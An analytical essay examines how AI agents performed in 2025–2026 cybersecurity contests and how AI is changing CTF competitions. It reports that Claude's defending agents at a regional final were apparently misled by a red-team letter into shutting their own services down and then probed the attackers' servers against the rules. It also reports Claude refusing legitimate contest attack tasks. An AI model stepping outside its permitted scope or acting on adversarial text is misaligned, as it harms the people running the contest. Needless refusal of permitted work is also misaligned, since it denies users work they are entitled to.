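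Anthropic concluded from the 2025 contests that AI would make defenders' work harder, at least in the near term, because it can automate simple attacks quickly but struggles with the persistence that defence requires. The results are consistent with this, but they do not compare attack and defence on equal terms, because Claude faced different opponents in each, with different tools and over different lengths of time.

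### A team of 30 to 40 agents

Anthropic returned to the western regional final on 27 March 2026. The fullest account is *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026) by qweary, a locksmith in their first season with the red team, the contest's attackers. According to qweary, two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents. The team finished fifth of nine, one place higher than Claude had a year earlier. Students from Stanford won, according to Stanford Applied Cyber. qweary believed this was the first all-AI blue team in a live contest of this kind, but was apparently unaware of Anthropic's entry in the same final in 2025.

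The agents had to defend the same network as the students and received the same injects, but the conditions differed in several ways.

| | Student teams | Claude's team |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 8 students | 30–40 agents |
| Use of Claude | $100 of credit from Anthropic | Unlimited, according to qweary |
| Physical equipment | Camera, thermal printer and, on the second day, a control panel for a simulated power plant | None of these |

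The missing equipment could have helped or hurt Claude's team. The red team repeatedly set off the lights and sirens on the students' control panels, and some teams unplugged theirs even though it lost them points. Claude's team avoided that distraction, but qweary does not say whether the team also lost those points.

Even with the extra credit and agents, Claude's team did worse than most of the student teams at keeping services running and lost more points to the red team than most of them did. qweary believes that it completed more injects than all the other teams combined, but adds that the judges found over half of its answers nonsensical, hallucinated or incomplete. Every team received the same injects, so qweary's estimate can be right only if the students answered very few or Claude sent several answers to each. The remaining answers may still have earned enough points to lift Claude's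 team to fifth place despite its poor defences.

The one-place improvement since 2025 is too small to show whether Claude had become a better defender. The student teams were different, the network was the largest the organisers had built for this event, and the attackers had improved. Swarnam, qweary's group of agents built on Claude Code, helped qweary submit more than 30 successful findings on the first day, up from five to ten in a whole event previously. The red team was therefore using Claude to attack the team that Claude was defending, and Anthropic paid for some of that use after qweary argued that it would be unfair to equip only the defenders.

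The students' credit also had a drawback, because one attacker broke into every blue team's router, found the keys to the teams' Claude accounts and read all their conversations with Claude.

### Letters to and from the red team

On the second day, one inject asked each team to print a message. Claude's team did not have the thermal printer, so it used an ordinary one to print a letter to the red team. The letter boasted that the AI never slept or got frustrated, and listed the attackers' tricks it claimed to have found, including a hidden account called "svc_backup". The account was real, but qweary had planted it as a decoy, hoping the defenders would remove it and feel safe while better-hidden access remained elsewhere.

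The red team replied that Claude had misidentified the attackers' control server, and suggested that it look more closely at some of the files and services it assumed were its own. Just afterwards, another attacker knocked out the defenders' router. When the router came back, the agents began restoring services, then started shutting them down again, apparently because they now suspected that the red team had tampered with them. They took a long time to correct themselves.

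qweary sees this as a demonstration of a known weakness, in which an attacker sends an agent text that turns it against its own interests. That is plausible, but the router failed at almost the same moment, and it may have caused some of the confusion. The suspicion was not absurd either, because the red team really had hidden things on the machines. People also fall for false messages. At the national final a month later, attackers posing as staff of the imaginary company persuaded a student team to hand over a username and password.

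Claude's team then began scanning and probing the red team's actual servers, which broke the rules. The national rules say that any team that attacks systems outside its own network "will be immediately disqualified". Regional events can vary the rules, and the organisers talked to the team instead of disqualifying it. A student team might not have received the same leniency, and without it Claude would have had no rank. The agents broke the rules while trying to do their job, a kind of failure that flag counts don't measure.

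All of this comes from one opponent, qweary, who had built a rival system and had asked Anthropic to sponsor the red team. He or she openly describes that system's problems, including a session in which Claude refused to take part in any attacks. But as an attacker, qweary saw the defenders mostly from outside and could only guess why the agents shut their services down.

### The national final

On 24 and 25 April 2026, another all-Claude team competed in the national final against ten student teams, most of them regional winners. It had up to 32 agents and worked with little help from Anthropic's employees, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The team finished seventh of 11, and Dakota State University won.

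The report concludes that AI systems cannot yet match the country's most promising computer science students. That is fair to say of the six teams that finished above Claude, but four strong student teams finished below it.

At this event the organisers assigned two to four attackers to each blue team, according to qweary's *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026). Claude's opponents were David Cowen and Evan Anderson, two experienced professionals who relied so heavily on Claude Code that they sometimes left it running while they went out for food. During one lunch, an agent noticed that a blue team had installed new software. It found the default password, broke in and shared the password with the other agents. If this was the team Cowen and Anderson were assigned to attack, the defenders who had left the default password in place were also Claude agents.

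The attackers relied on Claude, which makes the rank harder to interpret. Several found that Claude refused some of their requests, especially requests to attack a simulated water-treatment plant. If Cowen and Anderson had the same trouble, Claude's team may have faced weaker attacks than a team whose opponents worked by hand.

A break-in alone does not mean a team is bad in this contest. The students whom qweary's group attacked finished sixth, one place above Claude. The attackers took control of the system that manages the team's user accounts within 15 minutes, and later wiped a billing database. *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026), from UT San Antonio, identifies the sixth-placed team as the university's. Its captain, Derya Yavuz Ionescu, described rebuilding the identity systems from scratch while business requests kept arriving. The team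 was also the first to find malware that the red team had planted on every network, and removed it before the attackers could use it. A similar account of how Claude's agents recovered from attacks would be more informative than their rank, but none exists.

Claude's seventh-place finish may not be official. NCCDC's rules require competitors to be full-time students and exclude exhibition teams from the rankings. They also forbid tools that use cloud services outside the contest, which would ordinarily rule out a team of Claude agents. The organisers must have made an exception, but the rules do not specify how such a team would be classified.

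It is also unclear which models played in 2026. The letter at the regional final was signed "Claude (Anthropic Opus)", which suggests an Opus model but gives no version, and models sometimes get their own names wrong. The Times report discusses Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had recently restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, but does not say whether Mythos took part in the final.

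### Results that developers do and do not publish

OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published comparable entries in security contests. Palisade's staff, not OpenAI's, entered GPT-5 in the harder contests of 2025. OpenAI has entered its models in programming contests at AtCoder, a Japanese platform. The Decoder reports that one came second in a 2025 final and another won in 2026, with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. Google offered players an experimental security assistant, Sec-Gemini, in a contest it helped run at DEF CON in 2025, but this measured how useful people found AI, not how well it could compete.

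Because so few developers take part, the public record depends heavily on which results Anthropic chooses to release. In 2025 it published its failures along with its successes. Claude reached the top quarter in three of seven contests. If Anthropic had left out the two in which Claude solved nothing, that would have been three of five, and without the CCDC rounds as well, three of three. An Axios article published a few days before Anthropic's post did not mention PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier. Axios reported that Claude had outperformed nearly all of its human competitors in "basic" hacking contests, and a reader who missed the word "basic" would have greatly overestimated the model.

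The 2026 record is less complete. Anthropic's index of security research posts up to June 2026 includes no report on either final, although the company also publishes elsewhere. The ranks are public because a journalist and an opponent wrote about them. qweary also mentions two Anthropic teams in that season's qualifying round but doesn't give their results.

Anthropic probably has the data to fill many of these gaps. At the western final, it sponsored and logged the use of Claude by both the students and the red team. Combined with the records of its own agents, those logs could show how often the fellows stepped in, how many injects the agents really completed, and whether the agents shut down their services because of the red team's letter or because of the broken router.

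## Speed and completeness: the Dragos and Hack The Box events

Cybersecurity AI (CAI), the Alias Robotics system that led the AI entrants in AI vs. Humans, ran for only three hours in each of Palisade's contests. In October 2025 its developers ran it for most of a day in a 48-hour contest that Dragos, an industrial-security company, held for more than 1,000 teams. The problems concerned operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as power grids and factory machines. CAI briefly led the contest but did not solve every problem. Two Hack The Box events, in November 2025 and May 2026, provide more data on whether AI helps teams solve problems sooner, solve more of them, or both.

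### CAI at the Dragos contest

The contest had 34 problems worth 20,500 points in total. Many involved examining network recordings, event logs or unfamiliar programs. The detailed account of CAI's run comes from its developers, who also sell a version of the system. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, give these scores for the top six teams, before any deductions for hints:

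| Final place | Team | 7 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | Hours to reach 10,000 points |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Gr1dGuardi4ns | 8,700 | 18,900 | 19,900 | 7.47 |
| 2 | hxteam | 8,100 | 11,500 | 19,900 | 20.37 |
| 3 | OTóż.to | 8,700 | 14,700 | 19,900 | 7.13 |
| 4 | Adamastor | 10,900 | 16,300 | 18,900 | 5.59 |
| 5 | TugaPwners | 10,900 | 12,900 | 18,900 | 5.84 |
| 6 | CAI | 11,700 | 18,900 | 18,900 | 5.42 |

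CAI started slowly, with 2,900 points after two hours compared with 7,300 for Gr1dGuardi4ns. Its developers blame the manual work of fetching each problem and submitting each flag, which took up a large share of the time on short problems. CAI then sped up, passed 10,000 points after 5.42 hours and held first place between hours 7 and 8. Gr1dGuardi4ns had retaken the lead by hour 10. CAI found its last flag after 20.3 hours, having solved 32 of the 34 problems. The developers paused it at hour 24, and it finished sixth.

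People also gave CAI "minimal hints" and some guidance during the run, so the entry was not autonomous, and the developers call the system semi-autonomous. Manual work slowed it down on one 400-point problem, for which the organisers supplied a Windows program, a warning not to run it and a hint that the answer was "way simpler than string theory". CAI took the hint literally and searched the file for readable text strings. It found the flag 26 seconds after it started, but the scoreboard recorded it more than six minutes later, after CAI had run further checks and a person had submitted the flag.

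The developers' main claim is that CAI was 37% faster than elite human teams. It averaged 1,846 points an hour until it reached 10,000 points, compared with 1,347 for the five human teams that finished highest. But one of those five, hxteam, took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000, which lowers the human average. CAI's advantage is 18% without hxteam, and 3%, or about ten minutes, over Adamastor, the fastest human team. Early speed was also a poor guide to the final ranking, since hxteam finished second.

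CAI missed two problems, "Kiddy Tags – 1" (600 points) and "Moot Force" (1,000 points). No team solved Kiddy Tags. Only the top three teams solved Moot Force, and that problem accounts for the whole difference between their scores and CAI's. CAI tried brute force and timing attacks on Moot Force, with some human help, but failed to solve it.

The pause therefore probably made little difference to CAI's result. Its developers say they had chosen to limit the run to 24 hours for research purposes, but also that the remaining problems seemed to need specialist knowledge or creativity that the system lacked. On the second day, the winner gained 1,000 points and the other four teams in the table gained between 2,600 and 8,400, although the developers write that human teams gained only 1,000.

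Hints may have hurt CAI's ranking more than the pause did. Adamastor and TugaPwners also finished on 18,900 points, and CAI reached that total hours before either team, so it would normally have won the tie. But its developers had taken every available hint, and the published scores leave out the resulting deductions. These deductions probably explain the two lost places. CAI's official lead at hour 7 may therefore also have been smaller than the 800 points in the table.

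The developers also tried Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, on some of the same problems. It refused several malware and reverse-engineering tasks even though the prompt explained that they were for a contest. So a model's score can depend on whether it refuses tasks as well as on its skill.

A few days later, CAI joined another contest, UWSP Pointer Overflow, on day 51 of 64. It solved 44 problems in its first 8.5 hours and finished with 58, placing 21st of 635 teams. In a later paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that it would have reached the leaders' score if it had run for about 48 hours in total, twice as long as it did. That seems optimistic, because its pace had already fallen from about five problems an hour to roughly one, and the remaining problems were probably harder. They also rebuilt parts of the system so that it could recover from errors and save its progress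 during long runs. Its next contest was NeuroGrid.

### The same problems for teams with and without AI

At NeuroGrid, Hack The Box gave the same 36 problems to AI teams and human-only teams, in separate competitions, over 72 hours in November 2025. It published the results in March 2026 in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report for corporate security chiefs.

| | AI teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---:|---:|
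| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted a problem | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one | 87 | 441 |
| Most problems solved by one team | 32 | 36 |

Hack The Box describes the AI teams as having people in the loop, so they were AI-augmented, though the amount of human help varied. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entry that came fifth with 38 of the contest's 45 flags (some problems had more than one). 0ca solved no problems by hand, but launched the agents, watched for them to stop and prompted them to try something new when they gave up. For five problems, 0ca worked with Claude more interactively in Cursor, a programming tool.

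AI teams had a higher solve rate at every level, but their advantage narrowed among the strongest teams. Their advantage in speed grew.

| Teams compared | AI solve rate ÷ human solve rate | AI speed ÷ human speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| All active teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Hack The Box calculated the figure of 3.2 by dividing the AI solve rate by the human one for each problem, then averaging the 36 ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to problems that few people solve, so the figure does not mean that the average AI team solved 3.2 times as many problems. Suppose a contest has an easy problem that 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve, a ratio of 1.5, and a hard one that 5% and 1% solve, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 3.25, but the average AI team solved only about 1.6 times as many problems as the average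 human team.

Other figures in the report allow a rough comparison of the average AI and human teams. Among teams that solved at least one problem, AI teams solved an average of 27% of the problems and human teams 16%. Including active teams that solved nothing lowers these averages to about 20% and 7%, so the average AI team solved about 2.7 times as many problems as the average human team. Much of this gap arises because nearly three-quarters of active AI teams solved at least one problem, compared with 46% of active human teams.

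### Why the advantage shrinks at the top

The ratio has less room to grow when the human teams are strong. An AI group that solves every problem would solve ten times as many as human teams that solve 10%, but only 1.67 times as many as human teams that solve 60%.

Strong players also need less help with the problems that agents can handle. On problems rated "very easy", 42.6% of AI teams succeeded, compared with 19.1% of human teams. An agent that solves these problems makes a big difference to a beginner but only saves an expert time. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, by the security firm OtterSec, includes a sketch of a similar pattern, in which AI lifts weak players almost to the level of average ones while the best stay ahead. The sketch illustrates an argument and does not plot contest data.

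Agents may add little on the hardest problems. The AI teams' advantage peaked at 3.89 on medium problems and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. According to 0ca, no AI team solved Gemsmith, Mantra or The Bank That Breathed Numbers, but the best human team solved all three. The first two involved exploiting compiled programs, and the third was a blockchain problem. 0ca suspects that agents struggle with compiled programs partly because debuggers produce so much text that it fills the model's context window. Better tools could fix that without a change of model.

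Hack The Box attributes the limit to human creativity and claims "near-parity" among elite teams in coding and reverse engineering. Its figures do not support the near-parity claim well. It gives ratios of 2.09 and 2.17 for the two categories, so AI teams solved these problems at about twice the human rate. Both ratios are higher than the 1.69 for elite teams overall.

The elite figures come from a small sample. Five percent of the 120 active AI teams is six teams, compared with about 48 human teams. One or two unusually good or bad AI entries could have changed the 1.69 noticeably.

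### Who chose to enter with AI

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a "controlled comparison", but teams chose which competition to enter. People who can connect agents to a contest platform and pay for the models probably know more about computing than the average player and may be more determined to do well. The human-only competition also attracted many casual players, as 54% of its active teams solved nothing.

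This difference alone could produce a large ratio. Suppose AI gives no help, serious teams solve 30% of the problems and casual teams solve 5%. If 60% of AI teams are serious but only 10% of human teams are, AI teams would solve 20% on average and human teams 7.5%. That is a ratio of about 2.7, which happens to match the estimate from the real contest.

In this example the ratio would fall to 1 among the top 5%, because only serious teams would remain on either side. The real ratio was still 1.69, which is some evidence that AI helped. But self-selection could also have made that figure too high, if the AI competition attracted better elite players, or too low, if many of the best players preferred to compete without AI. Team size may have differed as well. *Neurogrid CTF* (diemoeve) describes how its author entered the human-only competition alone and finished in the top four. To measure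 the effect of AI properly, the organisers would have to assign teams at random to compete with or without it, or have the same teams do both.

The gap between 36 problems and 32 needs similar caution, because there were eight times as many active human teams as AI teams, which gave the human side many more chances to produce an exceptional result. If all 1,078 teams had been equally likely to come first, a human team would have had an 89% chance of winning. The result shows that some people could still solve problems that no AI team in the contest solved, but not that taking AI away from a strong team would help it finish.

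The speed figures cover only teams that solved a given problem, and Hack The Box does not explain when it started timing. If it measured from the start of the event, part of the speed advantage comes from working on many problems at once. 0ca, for example, spread all 36 problems across six machines at the start.

CAI's practice results also suggest that agents working without much help lose their speed advantage on hard problems. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* that, across 54 problems, CAI was 799 times as fast as people on very easy problems, but only 0.91 times as fast on hard ones and 0.65 times as fast on those rated "insane". The first figure is hugely inflated by the kind of idle time seen in the SpookyPass comparison. Idle time would favour CAI at every level, so its slower times on the hardest problems are stronger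 evidence than its lead on the very easy ones.

### Alias Robotics' claims about NeuroGrid

Alias Robotics says CAI came first among the AI teams with 41 of the 45 flags. Hack The Box does not name the winner in its report, but says the best AI team solved 32 of the 36 problems. That is consistent with 41 flags if the four missing flags belonged to four different problems. The two companies also give nearly the same number of registered AI teams, 155 and 156.

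The prize was less impressive than Alias Robotics suggests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI won a "$50,000 top prize", but according to 0ca, the $50,000 was in AI credits for the top three teams.

The developers make a more serious error when they compare CAI with people. They write that CAI scored 10,517 points in 64 minutes and that human teams needed more than 24 hours to do the same, which they present as a 20-fold speed advantage. But earlier in the same paper they attribute the 24 hours to 0ca, another AI entrant, which began with a free model to save money and later moved to stronger ones. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about human speed, and part of the gap between the two AI entries reflects their budgets.

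The paper also lists "Rank 1" at both Dragos and NeuroGrid as evidence that jeopardy contests have become a "solved game" for well-built agents. At Dragos, CAI held that rank for about an hour. At NeuroGrid, CAI competed only against other AI teams, and the best human team solved four more problems than the best AI team.

CAI slowed down at NeuroGrid as it had at Dragos. It solved 15 problems in the first hour and about 30 in the first eight hours, then took about another 35 hours to reach 41 flags. The extra hours may well have won it the contest, since its margin was only 1,925 points out of 33,917, but CAI still left some problems unsolved.

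### Agent accounts in the 2026 benchmark

Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark is an annual contest for company security teams of up to 30 people. The 2026 edition ran for five days in May. Hack The Box allowed AI as a "co-pilot" that could summarise files, suggest ideas and write scripts, but put fully or partly autonomous solving out of scope. Potential prizewinners might have to explain how they solved selected problems.

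Teams could nonetheless designate accounts for agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 such accounts across 54 teams. They made up 2.7% of registered accounts, submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. The average agent account therefore earned about 1.7 times as many points as the average account overall (4.6 ÷ 2.7). It submitted about 1.6 times as many flags, so the agents' flags were worth slightly more points than average.

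Only 46 of the agent accounts were active. If those 46 earned all the agents' points, their average score was about 3.4 times the average for registered accounts. But the second average includes people who signed up and never played, so the comparison overstates the agents' advantage.

Seventeen of the top 25 teams had at least one agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. Help Net Security observed that the teams using agents were the ones that least needed help.

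Hack The Box acknowledges that this does not prove agents caused the high ranks. Strong teams may adopt new tools earlier, or belong to companies with more money to spend on them. Their human members also earn far more points than the average player, so an agent on one of these teams could beat the contest average and still contribute less than its teammates.

The accounts are also a poor record of how much work AI did. A person could use a chatbot for every problem and submit the flags from an ordinary account. The rules gave teams some reason to do this, because they could lose a prize for obvious automation. An agent account might also submit a flag that a person had mostly worked out. A better test would compare each team's results from the years before and after it added agents, alongside those of similar teams that added none.

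### Earlier solves and more complete boards

The benchmark's results have changed considerably since 2024:

| Year | Median time of a solve, from the start of the event | Teams that solved every problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 1,564 minutes (26.1 hours) | 2 |
| 2025 | 978 minutes (16.3 hours) | 3 |
| 2026 | 827 minutes (13.8 hours) | 15 |

The median fell by 737 minutes, or 47%. Hack The Box regards AI as a leading cause, along with better preparation, reusable tools and familiarity with the platform, but says its data cannot separate their effects. About 80% of the fall came between 2024 and 2025, before most of the rise in full completions. If better agents drove both changes, one might expect them to happen closer together. Chatbots could still have helped people solve easier problems sooner in 2025, before agents were good enough to help with the hardest ones.

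The contest also changed between the two years. Hack The Box's *Cyber Skills Benchmark Report 2025* lists 66 problems for the 2025 event, which CTFtime says ran for four days. Hack The Box's page for 2026 lists 54 problems over five days. Teams had about 50% more time per problem in 2026, which must account for some of the increase in full completions. The extra day cannot explain why the median came earlier, since it gave teams more time for late solves. An easier mix of problems could explain both changes. Hack The Box describes the mix of difficulty as "comparable" in one place but lists changes in the mix of problems among its caveats.

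Even so, the 2026 results weaken the contrast between fast AI teams and thorough human ones. Only eight of the top 25 teams had no agent account, so at least seven of the 15 teams that solved every challenge had one. No AI team had done that at NeuroGrid six months earlier. The 2026 teams had up to 30 people to work on what the agents could not solve.

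## BSidesSF 2026 and the open contests that agents can clear

Two months before Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark, 16 teams solved every problem in the contest at BSidesSF, a community security conference in San Francisco. Anyone can enter, in teams of any size, and most of the problems are easy to medium for experienced players. Many hackers compete mainly in open weekend events like this one, so the result affects how to interpret an AI system's rank in any of them.

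### One team came close in 2025, and 16 finished in 2026

*CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by a player from the security consultancy Include Security, is the fullest first-hand account. The player entered alone in April 2025 and came fifth. Almost half the people in the room seemed to have ChatGPT open, but it could solve only the easy problems, which left those players more time for the hard ones. Only the winning team came close to solving everything.

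Eleven months later, no problem had fewer than 25 solves. The player does not think the problems had become much easier, and estimates a finish of about 75th without AI. The team in 75th place scored 3,379 of a possible 6,244 points, according to CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026). By that estimate, someone good enough for fifth place in 2025 would have earned just over half the available points in 2026 without AI.

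BSidesSF uses dynamic scoring, and its hardest problems can be worth ten times as much as its easiest. But at the end of the 2026 contest, the 52 problems were worth an average of only 120 points each. Most of the lower team scores are multiples of 100, so nearly every problem had probably dropped to a minimum of 100 points.

Most teams scored far below the maximum. Half of the 688 teams finished with 500 points or fewer, no more than 8% of the available points. These teams may have played without agents or used them only briefly. A team called "claude code" finished 143rd, but the name could easily be a joke.

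Include Security says that the top ten teams had fully automated their solving, and that most problems were solved within minutes of release. The winner published its software, but the claim about the other nine teams is based on what one competitor saw and heard. Include Security also says that Claude Code and Codex could solve everything except a few OSINT problems, which ask players to find facts in public sources. Sixteen teams solved those too, so some of those teams probably had human help.

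### How the winning system worked

The winner was Veria Labs, a company whose founders play for .;,;. (pronounced "smiley"), the top US team on CTFtime in 2024 and 2025. They built their system in a weekend. Veria Labs' *CTF Agent* describes how it works:

1. A small program checks the contest's website for new problems every five seconds.
2. A coordinator, itself a language model, assigns a group of solvers to each problem. By default there are five: two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, set to different levels of effort, and three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.3-codex.
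3. Each solver works in its own isolated environment, stocked with hacking tools, and keeps trying new approaches.
4. The coordinator reads the solvers' logs, passes useful findings from one to another and sends new instructions to any that are stuck.
5. The first solver to find the flag ends the race for that problem.

According to Include Security, the leading teams' software also submitted each flag as soon as it appeared in an agent's output. Nobody had to notice a new problem, choose a model for it or copy the answer into the website. The choice of model matters because GPT-5.4-mini solves the easiest problems quickly, while Opus at its highest setting is slow but reasons more deeply.

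Running several solvers also makes it more likely that one will succeed. If each has a chance p of solving a problem within an hour, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of n solvers succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five solvers each have an independent 30% chance of success, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. The real gain from using a group is smaller because models often get stuck in the same places.

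Veria Labs calls the system autonomous, but a person can send hints to its solvers during a contest. The company does not say whether anyone sent any at BSidesSF, so the winner may have been an autonomous entry or an AI-augmented team.

### When speed decides the ranking

All 16 teams with a full score had 6,244 points, so their order depended only on when each team submitted its last flag.

Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes for each of 52 problems. A team that can afford only one agent at a time will finish in a little over 17 hours, while a team running 52 at once, with the same model and instructions, will finish in 20 minutes. If the organisers release some problems later in the weekend, nobody can finish before the last release. The contest then becomes a race to notice and solve that last problem, so it makes sense to check the website every five seconds.

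Include Security concludes that winning now takes more and better agents and faster processors, and therefore more money. Veria Labs has not published its costs. Its example command runs on ten problems at once, which would mean 50 solvers with the default settings.

Include Security's player spent much less, using a $100-a-month Claude subscription whose weekly allowance just lasted the contest. The player gave each copy of Claude Code the same one-line instruction to solve the problem and keep track of progress, then switched between windows, occasionally steering an agent and trying some of the more interesting problems by hand. The company's team came 17th, 179 points short of a full score, probably because it missed one problem. An experienced player could therefore solve nearly every problem cheaply, and extra spending mainly affected the ranking among the top teams.

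CTFtime's world rankings make that order matter a great deal. The rating points it lists for BSidesSF fit this formula:

rating = 25 × (score ÷ top score + 1 ÷ place)

Veria Labs received 50 rating points, the runner-up 37.5 and the team in 16th place 26.6, all for solving the same problems. Include Security's team, which finished 17th with one fewer problem solved, received 25.8. The gap between first and 16th was more than 23 points, while the gap between 16th and 17th was less than one.

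### BearcatCTF: 24 hours without a player

A month before BSidesSF, an AI system entered BearcatCTF, a student-run contest at the University of Cincinnati. Claw-Stack's *BearcatCTF 2026 Case Study* (2026) reports that the company's system solved 40 of the 44 problems and came 20th of 362 teams. According to the study, a person watched a dashboard but did not intervene, which would make the entry autonomous. The scoreboard confirms the rank, but the evidence for autonomy comes only from the system's developers.

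The system had three agents, each running on a different Claude model. The first planned the work and never ran commands. The second carried out the first agent's instructions, and the third looked up techniques in a local library and on the web. They shared a record of what they had tried, because without it the second agent kept repeating failed attacks. The case study gives the contest's length as 48 hours, but CTFtime lists it as 24, as does one of the developers, Qiushi, in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*.

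Although the system solved 91% of the problems, its 3,084 points were only 70% of the winner's 4,415. The four problems it missed must have been worth at least 1,331 points in total, or about 333 each, compared with an average of 77 for those it solved. The developers say all four required interpreting images, which their agents did badly. But under dynamic scoring, most other teams must also have failed to solve problems that were still worth that much.

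The nine teams from sixth to 14th place all finished with 3,425 points. They had probably solved the same set of problems, perhaps because they were running similar agents or because the remaining problems were much harder. If some of the 19 teams above Claw-Stack's were also using agents, its rank understates how well it did against people.

### "The CTF scene is dead"

By May 2026 some experienced players thought open contests had lost their point. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who had competed with the leading international team TheHackersCrew, makes the case in detail. It acknowledges that players have always used tools, but argues that a model can now do the reasoning and write the solution, leaving a person only the flag to copy.

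The essay traces this change through successive models. GPT-4 could solve many medium problems, but strong teams still had to solve the hard ones to win. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly all the medium problems and some hard ones, and Claude Code made it easy to run a separate copy on each problem. A team could let its agents run for an hour and then work on whatever remained, so teams that refused to use AI were slower. With GPT-5.5, agents could solve much of what a small group of organisers could realistically write. The essay claims that AI has automated enough of the contest to change what a rank means, not that it can solve everything.

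The essay argues that beginners lose most. They used to see their progress as they climbed the rankings and joined better teams, but now they feel pressure to use AI before they have learned to work without it. Challenge authors have less reason to spend weeks writing a problem that an agent will solve in minutes, and employers learn less from an applicant's results. Some of the best contests have stopped, including PlaidCTF, in which Claude had solved nothing in April 2025.

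Some numerical evidence suggests that players are getting faster. *The Death of the CTF* (2026), a white paper, examines the time to the first full break-in on 423 practice machines that Hack The Box released between 2017 and 2025. That time fell by about 16% a year, halving roughly every four years. The drops were sharpest after language models arrived, ranging from 27% on "hard" machines to 67% on "insane" ones. But the decline includes years before language models could hack, and a growing number of players would also shorten the fastest time. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the pace changed than that AI alone caused the change.

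#### AI as another tool

In *CTFs and AI* (2026), the most detailed reply, an organiser of the Ph0wn contest argues that solving problems with AI takes skill, such as writing good instructions, building a suitable set of agents and knowing when to step in. For every problem in Ph0wn's feedback survey, some teams said AI had helped and others said it had not. For one group of problems, one team reported a fully automatic solution, while three said AI had been no use at all.

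The organiser also reports that 80% of respondents had no objection to AI. That figure includes the 30% who said they just wanted to win "with or without AI", an answer that may mean only that they would use whatever the rules allowed. Players who had already given up on contests would not have filled in the form.

Using AI in a contest can take skill, but not necessarily the security skill that the contest used to measure. In the conference talk *How I (my bots) went from developer to hacker in 2 hours* (2026), a software developer explains that the agents supplied the security knowledge while the developer picked targets and dealt with technical breakdowns. *Learning-focused CTFs are Facing a Restructure* points out that anyone can download Veria Labs' winning system, set it up and start collecting flags. As such systems spread, being able to build one will give teams less of an advantage.

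Some people compare language models to chess engines, which did not kill chess. The essay replies that chess players use engines for practice and analysis but may not consult them during a match. This is a good answer, but a similar ban is harder to enforce in hacking contests. Officials can watch two people at a chessboard, whereas an online CTF may have thousands of players at home, all of whom need a computer.

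#### Harder contests

Defenders of CTFs also point out that AI cannot yet solve every problem in the hardest ones. Include Security agrees that in early 2026 agents could not solve most problems at DEF CON or hxp, another difficult contest, although they had apparently solved hxp's cryptography problems in December 2025. With dynamic scoring, the winner can still depend on whatever hard problems remain.

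According to the essay, such contests cannot save the open format because few people reach them and most must first qualify through easier rounds. If agents can clear the qualifiers, fewer of the best players will reach the finals. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), a finalist's account, describes an event with this structure. The organisers worked hard to make the five problems in the on-site final resistant to language models, but the 50 finalists had qualified online over a weekend a month earlier. The finalist does not report that anyone qualified with an agent, but an online round does little to prevent it.

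#### Adapting the problems

Organisers could instead write problems that suit people better than models, but opinions differ on which problems those are. Players from a leading team told Include Security that models struggle with problems that require guesswork and have few precedents, though people usually dislike these problems. The Ph0wn organiser, however, finds AI generally better than people at guessing, and considers it fairly weak at optimisation, such as writing the shortest program that does a job. OtterSec thinks optimisation problems are nearly finished as contest problems because models are so good at improving a solution gradually.

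Ph0wn had more success with air-gapped problems, which run on equipment with no network connection. A player has to use the device in person, so a remote agent cannot take over. But this restricts what authors can build, and it would not work for a worldwide online event. In the organiser's experience, hiding instructions in a problem to mislead an agent works for only a couple of months before new models ignore them.

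### Contests that relied on trust

Several contests in 2026 changed their rules instead of their problems. In late March, KalmarCTF let teams appear on a second scoreboard if they declared that they made little use of language models. It offered no prizes on that scoreboard, so teams had no financial reason to lie. Three players praised the idea in CTFtime reviews. KalmarCTF left teams to police themselves, and the reviews don't show whether they kept to their declarations.

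UMassCTF (2026) went further and created a separate "Old Fashioned" division with the same problems. Teams could ask a chatbot questions or have it help with a script, but they could not hand an agent a problem and wait for the flag. This division also had no prizes. The organisers rejected monitoring software as too invasive and relied on honesty instead, and they said the experiment might fail.

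The UMassCTF divisions did not separate people from AI cleanly. A team in the Old Fashioned division could use a chatbot extensively and still follow the rules. It could also submit its flags in the regular division to earn CTFtime points, so the regular scoreboard could include teams that had used no agents. NeuroGrid had separated people from AI more clearly by running separate competitions, one of them human-only.

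LakeCTF, which students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL organise, banned all generative AI except translation software. *The no-LLM policy* explains that a total ban is easier to understand than a limit on agents, and that even free chatbots may soon solve many problems. The organisers say they will not enforce the ban. Players use their own computers and could run a model offline, so the organisers chose to trust them to comply, as they already trusted them not to share flags.

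The LakeCTF final brought together ten teams and 80 players for eight hours. EPFL (2026) quotes players who enjoyed competing without AI, and an organiser who valued being able to see the differences in skill between teams. Scores ranged from 1,843 for the winner to 657 for tenth place, whereas the top ten teams at BSidesSF all had the same score. LakeCTF's problems were also harder, so the ban on AI was not the only reason for the wider spread.

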